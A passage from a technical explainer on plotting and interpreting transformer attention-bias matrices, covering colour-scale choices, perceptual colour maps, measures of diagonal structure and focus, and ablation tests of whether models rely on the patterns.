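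This is better evidence than a pattern that looks regular, because the speed of seismic waves is known independently of the model. But it applies to only some of the heads. The supplementary plots, which cover every head in four selected blocks, show other heads with compact patterns or patterns that are broad in time. Wang and Zhu scaled the colours separately for each head because some biases range from about 0 to 8 and others from about 0 to 16, so equally dark bands in different heads' plots can differ in strength.

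Some heads also favour one direction in time, which Wang and Zhu cannot yet explain physically. An earthquake can reach either of two stations first, so one might expect a head that links matching arrivals to treat both directions alike. Perhaps one head attends to earlier arrivals and another to later ones. If so, the maps of some heads in the same layer should be approximate mirror images, which readers could check in the published maps.

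## Choosing colour scales so that heads can be compared

Wang and Zhu plot each head of their earthquake model on its own colour scale, which brings out the pattern in each head, but the same colour then means a different bias in each panel. A single scale gives each colour the same meaning in every panel, but it can make some heads' patterns too faint to see. Which scale is better depends on whether readers need to compare the shapes of the patterns or their strengths.

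### From a number to a colour

Plotting software turns a value v into a colour in two steps. It first works out how far v lies between a lower and an upper limit:

t = (v − lower)/(upper − lower)

The plotting software scales each value v linearly to a number t, which is 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper limit. It then looks up t in a colour map, an ordered list of colours, often 256 of them. A t of 0 gets the first colour and a t of 1 gets the last. Values outside the limits get the colour at the nearer limit. With limits of −8 and 0, a bias of −2 has t = 0.75, so its colour is three quarters of the way along the list. The mapping from v to t can also be non-linear. On a logarithmic scale, for example, equal ratios between values give equal steps along the list.

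By default, Matplotlib's imshow sets the limits of the colour scale to the smallest and largest values in the matrix. Calling it once per head therefore gives each panel its own scale. For a shared scale, the researcher has to pass the same limits to every call.

### How either scale can mislead

Suppose heads A and B each have a 10 × 10 bias matrix that favours the main diagonal. The bias is 0 on the diagonal in both, and everywhere else it is −0.1 in head A and −8 in head B. If each plot's colour scale runs from that head's minimum to its maximum, the diagonal gets the last colour and all other cells get the first, so the two plots look identical.

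If the content term is the same for every key, the favoured key in head A gets 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.1)) = 0.11 of the attention, barely more than the 0.10 it would get with no bias. In head B, it gets 1/(1 + 9e^(−8)) = 0.997. For another key to overtake the favoured one, its content term must be higher by more than 0.1 in head A and by more than 8 in head B.

A shared scale from −8 to 0 makes this difference visible. Head A's two values are then only about three colours apart out of 256, so its panel looks uniform, which fairly reflects how little effect the bias has.

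A shared scale works less well if one head has a much wider range than the others. LeViT's biases run from −20 to 7, so a difference of 2 covers only about 7 per cent of the range, yet it multiplies the odds of attending to one key over another by 7.4. In a third head, C, with a bias of −2 off the diagonal, the favoured key gets 0.45 of the attention, but a reader could easily miss the diagonal line on this scale. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), a paper on evaluating anonymised data, warns that in heatmaps generally, a few large values compress the visual range of the smaller ones.

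Variation unrelated to the pattern can also use up the colour range. In *VALL-T*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted how a speech model aligns phonemes with sound, using log probabilities. One map accumulates probability forwards from the start of the recording, and another accumulates it backwards from the end. Each shows only a faint line along the diagonal, but adding the two maps cell by cell makes the line much clearer. This is probably because the accumulated values drift steadily over the recording, and the two drifts cancel in the sum.

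Row constants can have a similar effect in a bias plot. If they range from 0 to 20 and a line is only 2 higher than its surroundings, most of the colour range shows differences between these constants, which do not affect attention. Row-centring should therefore come before setting the limits. Centring also makes shared limits meaningful, because without it two heads that attend identically could have quite different colours.

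### The black panel in the arithmetic study

Duan and colleagues scale the colours in each panel from that head's minimum to its maximum. ABC sets the strongest line in each head to 0, so 0 is at the top of the scale in every panel with lines. Head 5 in the multiplication figure has a bias of 0 everywhere, but its panel is black, so 0 has opposite colours in the same figure.

Head 5 blocks no positions, and the content term alone determines where it attends. But its panel is black, and in the paper's plots of ordinary attention, lighter colours mean higher weights. Readers who apply that convention here would conclude that the head blocks every position. The paper explains the black panel only in the text.

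The black may come from the plotting software. When the two limits are equal, the formula for t would divide zero by zero, so Matplotlib sets t to 0 instead. This selects the first colour, which is black or nearly black in several popular colour maps.

Blocked cells cause a different problem. If the minimum is minus infinity, t is undefined, so the program has to deal with these cells before it can set any limits. It can mark them as missing or replace them with a finite number, such as −10. The paper does not specify which method it used, and the choice changes the picture. Here is what happens in a head with two surviving lines:

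| Cells | Bias | t if blocked cells are missing | t if blocked cells become −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest line | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker line | −0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Blocked cells | −∞ | none (separate colour) | 0 |

When the content terms are equal, a key on the weaker line gets 61 per cent as much attention as one on the strongest line. Marking blocked cells as missing puts the weaker line at the bottom of the colour scale, where it would also be if its bias were −5 and its keys got less than 1 per cent as much attention as those on the strongest line. Replacing the blocked cells with −10 makes the two lines look almost the same. If only one line survives and the blocked cells are missing, the colour scale's two limits are equal again, so the line gets the same colour as head 5's empty matrix.

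ABC has already given every head a maximum of 0, so a shared colour scale would only have needed a common lower limit.

### Whether darker means more

Readers who expect dark colours to mean high values could also misread the black panel as a strong preference for every position. Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, tested how common this expectation is. They showed 30 people grids of 8 × 8 coloured cells, about the size of a small bias matrix, that supposedly recorded sightings of alien animals. Participants had to decide as quickly as possible whether there were more sightings in the left half of the grid (early in the day) or the right half (late). A legend showed whether dark or light meant more, which varied between trials. Each participant completed 1,600 trials.

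Overall, people answered faster when darker colours meant larger values. With two colour maps that run through reds, oranges and yellows, this was equally true on white and black backgrounds. With a plain grey scale, the advantage disappeared on black. Schloss and colleagues attribute this to a second expectation, that more opaque areas have larger values. On a black background, the dark end of a grey scale looks transparent and the light end looks opaque, so the two expectations conflict.

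They tested this explanation in a second experiment, again with 30 people in the analysis. The colour maps were blends of black and white, black and blue, or blue and white, and each appeared on backgrounds of all three colours. The background had the same general pattern of effects for all three blends. Depending on the background, the expectation about opacity could cancel or reverse the one about darkness.

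Participants in both experiments were correct in about 97 per cent of trials, so an unexpected colour scale mostly slowed them down. Readers are more likely to misread a figure that has no legend. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, note that colour bars often disappear when people crop or reproduce a figure.

In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026), people read colour maps faster when the colour bar had larger values at the top, and using dark colours for large values helped more with this layout.

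Many attention plots show high values in light colours, the opposite of what these experiments support. Matplotlib's viridis, magma and inferno maps all run from dark to light unless the user chooses the reversed version. Specialists may be used to this. Duan and colleagues, for example, write that the correct attention pattern should "light up" the anti-diagonal. For a general audience and a white page, a map from pale to dark fits both the expectation that darker means more and the expectation that more opaque means more. On a black slide, these expectations conflict if the map fades into the background. Schloss and colleagues therefore recommend dark colours for large values and a map that does not appear to vary in opacity on any background.

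### Rainbow and uniform colour maps

In a perceptually uniform colour map, equal differences in value look equally large. Rainbow maps such as jet, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, distort these differences. To measure the distortion, Crameri and colleagues calculated the perceived difference between neighbouring colours along the map, added these up, and compared the running total with the straight line that a uniform map would produce. In jet, the error exceeds 7 per cent of the data range. On a scale from −20 to 7, this is about as large as the difference of 2 that makes up head C's entire pattern.

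Jet has a wide green band in which real differences are hard to see. Its brightest colour, yellow, falls between the middle and the top of the scale, so it draws the eye to values that have no special importance. For example, the biases in an ALiBi matrix decline evenly with distance, but in jet the plot would have a bright yellow stripe parallel to the main diagonal, about a third of the way to the farthest key. A reader might conclude that the head favours that distance.

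Experiments generally support uniform maps for judging the size of a value. In *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance*, climate scientists judged differences in magnitude significantly more accurately when lightness changed steadily along the scale. They still preferred the rainbow map and felt most confident and accurate with it, so a researcher's own impression of which map is clearest is not a reliable guide. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that uniform maps substantially reduced errors in detecting narrowed arteries.

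The evidence is less clear for recognising patterns. The climate scientists were no better at comparing spatial patterns when lightness changed steadily. Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, describes the evidence against rainbow maps as mixed and sometimes contradictory, and *Science in a Blink* (2024) cites studies in which colourful, non-uniform maps helped people interpret data. This may be because people divide a rainbow into named colours. The University of Washington's *CSE442 Color* lecture slides cite research in which easily named colours helped people tell distributions apart, although rainbow maps were poor for comparing values. A rainbow map might therefore help a researcher notice an unusual head, but it is a poor choice for showing which of two heads has the stronger bias.

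Among maps with steadily changing lightness, those that also change hue seem best for comparing values. Schloss and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Heer in which people judged the relative distances between colours better with such maps than with single-hue or rainbow-like ones. Viridis is one such map, but in *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025), participants underestimated the size of a region in viridis compared with Blues, a single-hue map. Colour had no significant effect on their judgement of the region's orientation. If these results also apply to bias plots, viridis could make a band look narrower than it is but should not change the apparent direction of a line.

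The same study compared side-by-side panels with an animation that showed them in turn. With side-by-side panels, viewers recognised large patterns more easily but made more errors in locating them. Such errors matter for anti-diagonals, where a shift of a few columns can mean a different operand. Putting tick marks at the same key positions in every panel should help.

Colour-vision deficiency is another reason to avoid rainbow maps. *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency* reports that it affects up to 8 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women. Its most common form makes red and green hard to distinguish. The paper introduces cividis, a uniform map that looks almost the same to people with and without red-green deficiency. A quick way to check any other sequential map is to convert the plot to grey. If lightness changes steadily along the colour map, the order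 of the values is still visible.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows how much the choice of scale matters for the three heads from the earlier example. It gives the contrast between the diagonal and the other cells as a percentage of the full colour range. Subtracting each row's highest bias before exponentiating makes the highest value in every row 1.

| Scale | Head A (−0.1) | Head C (−2) | Head B (−8) |
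|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's own limits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shared, −8 to 0 | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Shared, −20 to 7 | 0.4 | 7 | 30 |
| Exponentiated, 0 to 1 | 10 | 86 | 100 |
| Softmaxed, 0 to 1 | 1 | 39 | 100 |

Shared limits allow direct comparison, but a single head with extreme values can make all the others look blank. Ignoring the most extreme values when setting the limits can prevent this. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) sets the upper limit at the 99th percentile, so the top 1 per cent of values all get the last colour. The paper uses separate limits to examine one component of its data across images and shared limits to compare the size of different components.

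Percentile limits are risky for bias matrices because a line covers so few cells. In a 128 × 128 matrix, the main diagonal makes up only 0.8 per cent of the cells. If it is the only strong line, the 99th percentile is a background value, and the line gets the same colour as the highest background values. It is safer to choose the limits by hand and state how many cells lie outside them.

**A printed range** above each panel takes almost no space. With "−0.1 to 0" above head A and "−8 to 0" above head B, a careful reader can see that the identical pictures show biases of very different sizes. It is uncertain whether most readers would make this adjustment. In two experiments with 300 participants in total, *Magnitude Judgements Are Influenced by the Relative Positions of Data Points* found that people judge the size of a value partly by its position within the axis limits. Per-panel scales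 put every head's largest value at the top of its colour bar, so a similar effect could make weak heads seem strong even with the ranges printed above them.

**Both versions side by side** show the shape of each pattern and its relative strength but double the number of panels. That is manageable for 8 heads, but the smallest Swin model would need 276 panels. One solution for large models is an interactive overview, which *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) provides for a model with 136 attention maps. Each head is a small rectangle coloured by the share of keys needed to account for 90 per cent of a query's attention. With equal content terms, this share would be 90 per cent for head A and 10 per cent for head B. The colour does not show which positions a head attends to, so the user selects a head to see its full map. All the maps use the same scale, from beige for a weight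 of 0 to brown for 1.

**A diverging colour map** has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side. After row-centring, it shows which keys have a bias above the row's average and which have one below it. The limits have to be symmetrical around zero, such as −8 and 8. With limits of −20 and 7, the neutral colour would fall at −6.5, and a bias of 0 would look well above average.

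Symmetrical limits can waste much of the colour range. After row-centring, head B has values of 7.2 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, so its plot hardly uses the negative half. Strong colours at both ends may also lead readers to mistake a strongly suppressed position for a strongly favoured one. Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss found in *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias* (2026) that people expect more saturated colours to mean larger quantities.

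**Exponentiated values** have a natural scale from 0 to 1 for every head, so no extreme head can distort the limits. Head C's line is clearly visible, but biases of −8 and −20 look the same. Softmaxed values have the same natural scale and are closer to actual attention, but their colours fade as the number of keys grows.

**A separate colour for masked cells** works only if it appears nowhere else on the scale, so grey is unsuitable for a grey scale or a diverging map with a grey midpoint. The colour also needs its own legend entry. Large masked areas can affect how the remaining cells look, because a colour's appearance depends on the colours next to it. Crameri and colleagues therefore recommend leaving gaps between heatmap tiles. Gaps are practical for a matrix with 4 rows and 9 columns, but not for one with 128 rows. The smaller matrix also has room for a number in each cell.

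The following Matplotlib code combines several of these remedies for an array `B` that contains the prepared matrices of several heads:

```python
import numpy as np
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

M = np.ma.masked_invalid(B)            # minus infinity becomes missing
lo, hi = M.min(), M.max()              # limits shared by all heads
cmap = plt.colormaps["Blues"].with_extremes(bad="0.6")   # missing = grey

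fig, axes = plt.subplots(2, len(M))
for h in range(len(M)):
    axes[0, h].imshow(M[h], cmap=cmap)                   # own limits
    axes[0, h].set_title(f"{M[h].min():.1f} to {M[h].max():.1f}")
    im = axes[1, h].imshow(M[h], cmap=cmap, vmin=lo, vmax=hi)
fig.colorbar(im, ax=axes[1])
```

The upper row shows the shape of each head's pattern, with its range printed above, and the lower row shows its strength on a common scale. If the arithmetic study's multiplication figure were drawn this way, head 5 would still have a misleading colour in the upper row because its two limits are equal. In the lower row, head 5 would be dark blue throughout, like the strongest lines in the other heads, as long as some line in another head is below 0. Head 5 would have no grey, which would show that it blocks nothing.

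## Measuring what the picture suggests

Even on a good colour scale, two readers may disagree about whether a faint streak is a line, or which of two heads has the stronger line. They can settle some of these disagreements by measuring how closely a matrix follows lines, how sharply the head focuses, and how large the bias is compared with the content term.

### How much of the matrix consists of lines

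In a matrix made entirely of diagonal lines, a cell's diagonal determines its value. To measure how close a real matrix comes to this, replace every cell with the average of its diagonal and calculate the share of the variance that these averages explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(B_ij − l_ij)² / Σ(B_ij − m)²

Here l_ij is the average of the line through cell (i, j), m is the average of the whole matrix, and both sums run over all cells. R² is 1 if every line is constant and 0 if all lines have the same average. The same formula works for anti-diagonals and columns. Here is an invented row-centred matrix from a head that roughly reverses three tokens:

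| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Query 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Query 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The matrix average is 0 and the squared values add up to 22. The averages of the five anti-diagonals are −2, −1, 2, −0.5 and −1. The squared differences between each cell and the average of its anti-diagonal add up to 2.5, so R² is 1 − 2.5/22, or 89 per cent.

The diagonals of the same matrix explain 58 per cent, even though the head reverses its input. This is close to chance, because a fit with five free values for nine cells would explain much of any matrix. For random noise, row-centred in the same way, diagonals and anti-diagonals each explain 56 per cent on average and columns explain 33 per cent, so only the anti-diagonal result is clearly above chance.

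On average, L lines fitted to N cells of unstructured noise explain (L − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance. A matrix with 7 rows and 15 columns, the size for adding seven-digit numbers, has 105 cells and 21 diagonals, so the chance level is 20/104, or 19 per cent, for diagonals and 14/104, or 13 per cent, for columns. Row-centring raises these figures to 20 and 14 per cent. In a 128 × 128 matrix, the chance level for diagonals is below 2 per cent. Shuffling the cells within each row a thousand times and refitting the lines gives a chance level for a matrix of any shape, including a masked one.

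Explaining more variance than chance is still weak evidence for a particular direction, because real matrices are smoother than noise. If the bias in a square matrix rises steadily from left to right, columns explain all of the variance, but diagonals and anti-diagonals each explain exactly half. All three results therefore belong in any report of the measurement.

Wennberg and Henter used this R² in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* to measure how close a matrix is to a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal. They applied it to the dot products of the position vectors in several versions of the language model ALBERT. Both R² and average scores on five language benchmarks rose from version 1 to version 2, which had trained for longer. This is a correlation across a few models, so it does not show that constant diagonals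 caused the better scores.

Their colour maps also show that, in most BERT models, the diagonals are much clearer in the first 128 × 128 block than elsewhere. Wennberg and Henter attribute this to the use of 128-token sequences for the first 90% of training. The choice of cells therefore matters, because an R² for the full 512 × 512 matrix would mix well-trained positions with barely trained ones.

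R² has other limits as a description of a head. It stays the same if the whole matrix is multiplied by 100, rises as much for a line of strongly avoided positions as for a line of favoured ones, and does not depend on where the strongest line is. A simple supplement is the expected line's lead, which is its average minus the average of the other cells in the same rows. In the reversal example, the lead is 2 − (−1) = 3, which multiplies a key's relative weight by about 20.

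A high R² can also come from the model's design. T5's bias matrices reach 100 per cent for diagonals even when the table holds random numbers. In the arithmetic study, the informative R² would be that of the averaged scores before ABC searches them for lines.

### Fitting several directions at once

A matrix may contain diagonal and vertical lines together, as some of the multiplication heads do. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, fitted all the attention scores of a Llama 3.2 language model with a sum of three parts:

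s_ij ≈ a(i − j) + b(i) + c(j)

The sum has one number for each distance, one for each query and one for each key. Its correlation with the real scores was 0.865, so it accounts for about 75 per cent of their variance. Han and Ji point out that the query part b(i) has no effect on attention, but it still counts towards the correlation. Subtracting each row's mean from both the scores and the fit would give a correlation that reflects only differences between keys.

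The split into three parts is also not unique. ALiBi's bias is −m(i − j), which equals −mi + mj. The −mi term is constant within a row, so softmax removes it and leaves mj, which rises with key position and is the same for every query. A plot of the full bias has diagonal stripes and a plot of mj alone has vertical ones, yet both produce identical attention. Over the unmasked half of the matrix, diagonals explain 100 per cent of the full bias but only 25 per cent of mj. For any steady slope, then, "diagonal" and "vertical" describe the same preference, though a sharp line does not have this ambiguity. Han and Ji used ridge regression, which penalises large values and so selects one of the equivalent answers.

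### How sharp the focus is

Entropy measures how spread out a row of attention weights is. It is −Σ a_j ln a_j, where a_j is the weight of key j. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of keys, which is 1 if one key gets all the attention and 10 if ten keys share it equally.

Kurtosis, by which Battenberg and colleagues sorted the heads of their speech model, instead measures how far a few values stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The two measures can disagree completely, as they do for the three diagonal heads from the discussion of colour scales:

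| Head (bias off the diagonal) | Weight of favoured key | Effective number of keys | Kurtosis of a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−0.1) | 0.11 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| C (−2) | 0.45 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| B (−8) | 0.997 | 1.03 | 8.1 |

Kurtosis ignores scale, so a trivial peak gets the same score as a decisive one. Entropy after softmax captures the difference, but it is just as low for a head that attends to one random key in each row as for a head with a perfect diagonal.

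Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, combined three measures to separate such cases. Globalness is the average entropy of the rows. Verticality averages all rows into one and takes the negative of its entropy. Diagonality is minus the sum of each weight times its distance |i − j| from the main diagonal, divided by the square of the sequence length. Four idealised heads with four tokens would score as follows:

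| Head | Globalness | Verticality | Diagonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in order | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Reverses | 0 | −1.39 | −0.50 |
| Always attends to key 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Attends uniformly | 1.39 | −1.39 | −0.31 |

A head with low globalness and low verticality focuses on one key at a time, and that key changes from row to row. Diagonality is lower for a perfect reversal than for uniform attention. It is also reduced for shifted lines, which Yang and colleagues found to be common. None of their speech models had a sharply focused head on the main diagonal. When the line is known for a task, distance from that line is a better measure. In the problem 0123+0748, the distance for a head that reads the first number would be |j − (5 − i)|.

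Diagonality scores also need a baseline. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, scaled the distances in each row so that 1 means all attention is on the main diagonal and 0 means it is as far away as possible. In their 12-layer speech recogniser, the average score rose from 0.575 in the lowest layer to 0.925 in the highest. Uniform attention over a long recording would score about 0.56, so the lowest layer shows almost no preference for the diagonal, but the change in the upper layers is real.

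*DEFORMER* (2022), another speech recognition paper, notes that sequence length also affects the bounds of globalness, verticality and diagonality. Researchers can therefore compare heads only if they measure them on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues avoided comparing the three scales directly by ranking the heads on each one and classifying a head by its highest rank.

### Scoring a path that changes speed

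As in Very Attentive Tacotron, a speech model's attention often follows a bent path that no single diagonal fits. *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score for such paths, the Optimal Alignment Score. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best route through a table, selects one text token for each speech step. From one step to the next, the path may stay on the same token or move forward by one. The score is the attention on the best path divided by all the attention from speech to text.

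Take four speech steps, three text tokens and these weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Step 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The best path visits tokens 1, 1, 2 and 3. Its weights add up to 2.8 out of a total of 4, so the score is 0.70.

Wang and colleagues synthesised 400 difficult sentences with the speech model CosyVoice2 and averaged the five highest head scores for each sentence. This average correlated with the word error rate with a strength of 0.638, accounting for about 41 per cent of the variance in errors. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 8 and 9 of 24.

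In the algorithm as printed, the path can start and end anywhere and stay on one token throughout. A head that gives token 1 a weight of 0.9 at every step would score 0.90, while the head that follows the text scores 0.70. Requiring the path to run from the first token to the last would reduce the first score to 0.48 and leave the second unchanged. The score also does not count attention outside the text. This is not a problem in ordinary cross-attention, but in CosyVoice2, where speech tokens can also attend to earlier speech, a head with 2 per cent of its attention on the text could still score close to 1.

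*AlignDPO* (2026) uses a different score, based on CTC, a loss function from speech recognition. The score adds up the probabilities of all forward paths instead of selecting the best one. CTC paths have to include every text token in order, so a vertical line scores badly. Lower values mean a sharper alignment, and *AlignDPO* selects heads with values below 2.

Both scores measure forward movement, so the researcher has to reverse the order of the columns before applying them to a head that attends to its input in reverse. They also miss heads that are useful in other ways. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) notes that some heads attend strongly to early parts of a recording even when the output is correct, and that entropy is a useful signal for heads without a clear diagonal.

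### How large the bias is beside the content term

A bias that plots as a perfectly straight line may still not change which key gets the most attention. Suppose the bias favours key 1 over key 2 by 2, while the content term favours key 2 by 5. Key 2's score is then higher by 3, so it gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention as key 1. Without the bias, it would get e⁵, or about 148, times as much.

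To make this comparison for a whole head, run the model on real inputs, row-centre both the bias and the content term, and calculate the standard deviation of each over all available cells. Both terms must include the model's own scaling. The first section's example had a bias of (0, 0, 2) and content terms of (2, 1, 0) on input A and (0, 2, −1) on input B:

| Row-centred term | Standard deviation over both inputs |
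|---|---|
| Bias | 0.94 |
| Content term | 1.05 |
| Score (their sum) | 0.67 |

The standard deviation of the bias is 141 per cent of the score's, and that of the content term is 158 per cent, so neither term is negligible. Both figures exceed 100 per cent because the two terms partly cancel: the bias favours key 3, while the content term disfavours it on both inputs.

The same caution applies to a decomposition by Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*. They trained small models to match images with captions, as CLIP does. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and a caption might state that object 17 is to the left of object 19. The simplest image encoder has one layer with four heads. Only the attention of the class token, an extra position that represents the whole image, affects the encoder's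 output.

For this token's row, the standard deviation of X W_QK Xᵀ, one part of the score, was 76, 77, 91 and 76 per cent of the whole score's standard deviation in the four heads. W_QK combines the query and key matrices, and X is the sum of the token vectors and the position vectors, so this part contains both content and position. So does the other part that varies between keys, which comes from a learned vector added to every query. The percentages therefore don't separate the share due to content from the share due to a positional bias. If the two parts were uncorrelated, their variances would add but their standard deviations would not, so where the first part is 76 per cent, the other would be 65 per cent, not 24.

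Yamamoto and colleagues then split X W_QK Xᵀ into the four products of token and position vectors. The product of the query's token vector with the keys' position vectors rises or falls steadily across the image. This gradient makes one head favour the object on the right, whatever it is, and removing this product reduced the model's ability to tell left from right more than removing any other product. In the class token's row, the query's token vector is the same for every image, so this product acts exactly like a row of a bias matrix, but a plot of the position-with-position product alone would not show it.

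They also derived how large a positional preference must be to outweigh an object's identity. Let Π be the lead the right-hand object gets from its position and T the lead it gets from its identity. Its total lead is Π + T, and if the two objects trade places, the new right-hand object's lead is Π − T. The head prefers the right-hand object in both arrangements only if Π > |T|. With Π = 2 and T = 1.5, the leads are 3.5 and 0.5, so the head prefers the right-hand object both times. With Π = 2 and T = 5, they are 7 and −3, so the head prefers the same object in either position.

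This suggests that a more informative measure than average spread is the share of real cases in which the positional lead between the keys that matter exceeds the content lead. Yamamoto and colleagues classified each head's behaviour on each image this way. The share of position-driven cases was close to the difference between how often the head attended mainly to one side and how often it attended mainly to the other.

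### A preference can sit in either term

All these comparisons depend on where the model stores a preference. For any matrix M that depends only on position,

content + B = (content + M) + (B − M)

Both sides give the same scores and therefore the same attention. If the query and key vectors contain position information, the content term can supply some or all of M, and training determines how M is split between the content term and the bias. A weak bias may then mean either that the head ignores position or that its content term already provides the positional preference.

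Wennberg and Henter added a learned distance bias to ALBERT, which already had position vectors. They describe the two as jointly modelling position. The bias raised accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 83.8 to 84.8 per cent. When they neutralised the position vectors, the same kind of bias raised accuracy from 78.8 to 81.6 per cent. How much a bias contributes therefore depends on what else in the model encodes position.

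The preference can exist even without a bias matrix. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) includes an explicit matrix B only for schemes such as T5's and ALiBi, not for rotary encoding. But Han and Ji found that the scores of their Llama model, which uses rotary encoding, are close to the sum of a positional part and a content part. For a given query vector, the positional part depends on distance and the content part depends on the key. This sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the real scores. The positional part also changes with the query vector, so one fixed matrix would not capture all of it.

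The clearest example of duplication comes from image classifiers. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione added a learned bias for each key to every head of a trained model and continued training. Nothing in the training objective linked this bias to the query-key scores. They compared the bias with the average query-key score in each column, over 200 images. The correlation was about 0.98 in the last layer and about 0.5 in the early layers, where it was sometimes near zero or negative in individual heads.

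In the deep layers, then, the bias and the content term favour the same keys. A plot of either one alone would show the right columns but understate the total preference. The correlation does not measure how much each contributes, because it would be the same if the bias were scaled to one tenth the size of the column averages.

Herr and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model from scratch without the query-key term in its last four layers, so that the bias alone determined attention there. Its accuracy on 100 classes of images was 80.28 per cent, compared with 80.12 for the ordinary model. Removing the term from the last eight layers reduced accuracy to 79.22. The last four layers could therefore do without query-dependent attention, and whether their preference appeared in the bias or the query-key term depended largely on the model's design. This bias depends on what each image patch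 contains, so the experiment shows that preferences can move between terms but does not measure how often positional preferences do.

Measuring the attention weights avoids the problem, because they are the same however the scores are split. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* does this with a block-swapping method. If the average attention weights at two block positions are 0.8 and 0.2 both before and after the swap, their cosine similarity is 1, which indicates a positional head. If the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the similarity falls to 0.47 and returns to 1 only when the pair is reversed, which indicates a head that follows content.

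Uniform attention gets a score of 1 on both comparisons. The paper proves that a head can be almost fully positional and almost fully content-driven on the same input only if its attention scores are nearly equal for all keys, so high values on both comparisons indicate an unfocused head. In addition problems, swapping the two numbers is a natural test because the answer stays the same. When 0123+0748 becomes 0748+0123, a head that has learned to read the first number should still attend to positions 1 to 4, whether that preference comes from its bias matrix or from its query and key vectors.

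## Testing whether the model relies on the pattern

Swapping the two numbers in an addition problem can show that a head keeps attending to the same positions, but not that the answer depends on the information the head gets from them. Researchers may use a plot with a clean line to support any of four claims, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The bias has this shape | The prepared matrix and a measure of how closely it follows the line |
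| The head attends this way on real inputs | Attention weights from those inputs |
| The output depends on the pattern | A change to the pattern, followed by a change in the output |
| The model computes by this method | Correct predictions about several parts of the model, including specific errors |

In the multiplication example, the first claim would be that a head's bias is highest at position 6, which holds the single digit. The second would be that the head attends mostly to position 6 on real problems, which is false if the content term outweighs the bias. The third would be that the answer changes when the head can no longer attend to that position. The fourth would be that the model multiplies each digit of the long number, starting from the lowest, by the digit at position 6 and adds the carry.

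Attention maps rarely settle the fourth claim, even for very small models. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) plots the attention of a model with three heads that adds five-digit numbers. The plots show that the model works from the highest digit to the lowest, but they don't show what each head calculates.

### The debate over attention as explanation

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers came to separate the second claim from the third. Early studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they referred to, and many people treated attention maps as explanations of a model's decisions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended words often had little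 effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter responded the same year by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model uses. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg described ways to test faithfulness. Removing the supposedly important parts should harm the model's performance, and removing the others should not. Researchers now commonly use attention maps to form hypotheses and ablation to test them.

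In the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, two heads have almost equally concentrated attention, with entropies of 0.22 to 0.24. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that ablating one of them had about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer. Ablating the other had little effect, although its attention would look just as concentrated in a plot.

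### Setting the bias to zero

The simplest intervention is to set the whole bias matrix to zero in a trained model, leaving any masks in place.

*FlashBias* reports this test for SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 24 layers and a 576 × 576 bias matrix for each head. Removing the biases reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 87 to 9 per cent and its top-five accuracy from 98 to 19 per cent, so the model clearly depends on its biases as a whole.

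The test removed every head's bias in every layer at once, so it does not show that any particular visible shape matters. The fall could come from strong lines in a few heads or from weak gradients in many. The test also does not show that the task requires biases, because the rest of the model had trained with them and could not adapt to their removal. When Graham and colleagues trained LeViT with position vectors in place of its biases, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

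Another experiment in *FlashBias* comes closer to testing whether the pattern's shape matters. To speed up SwinV2-B, it replaces many of the bias matrices with low-rank approximations, which are sums of a few simple matrices. Accuracy falls from 87.142 to 87.126 per cent, so the detail that the approximations leave out contributes little to it.

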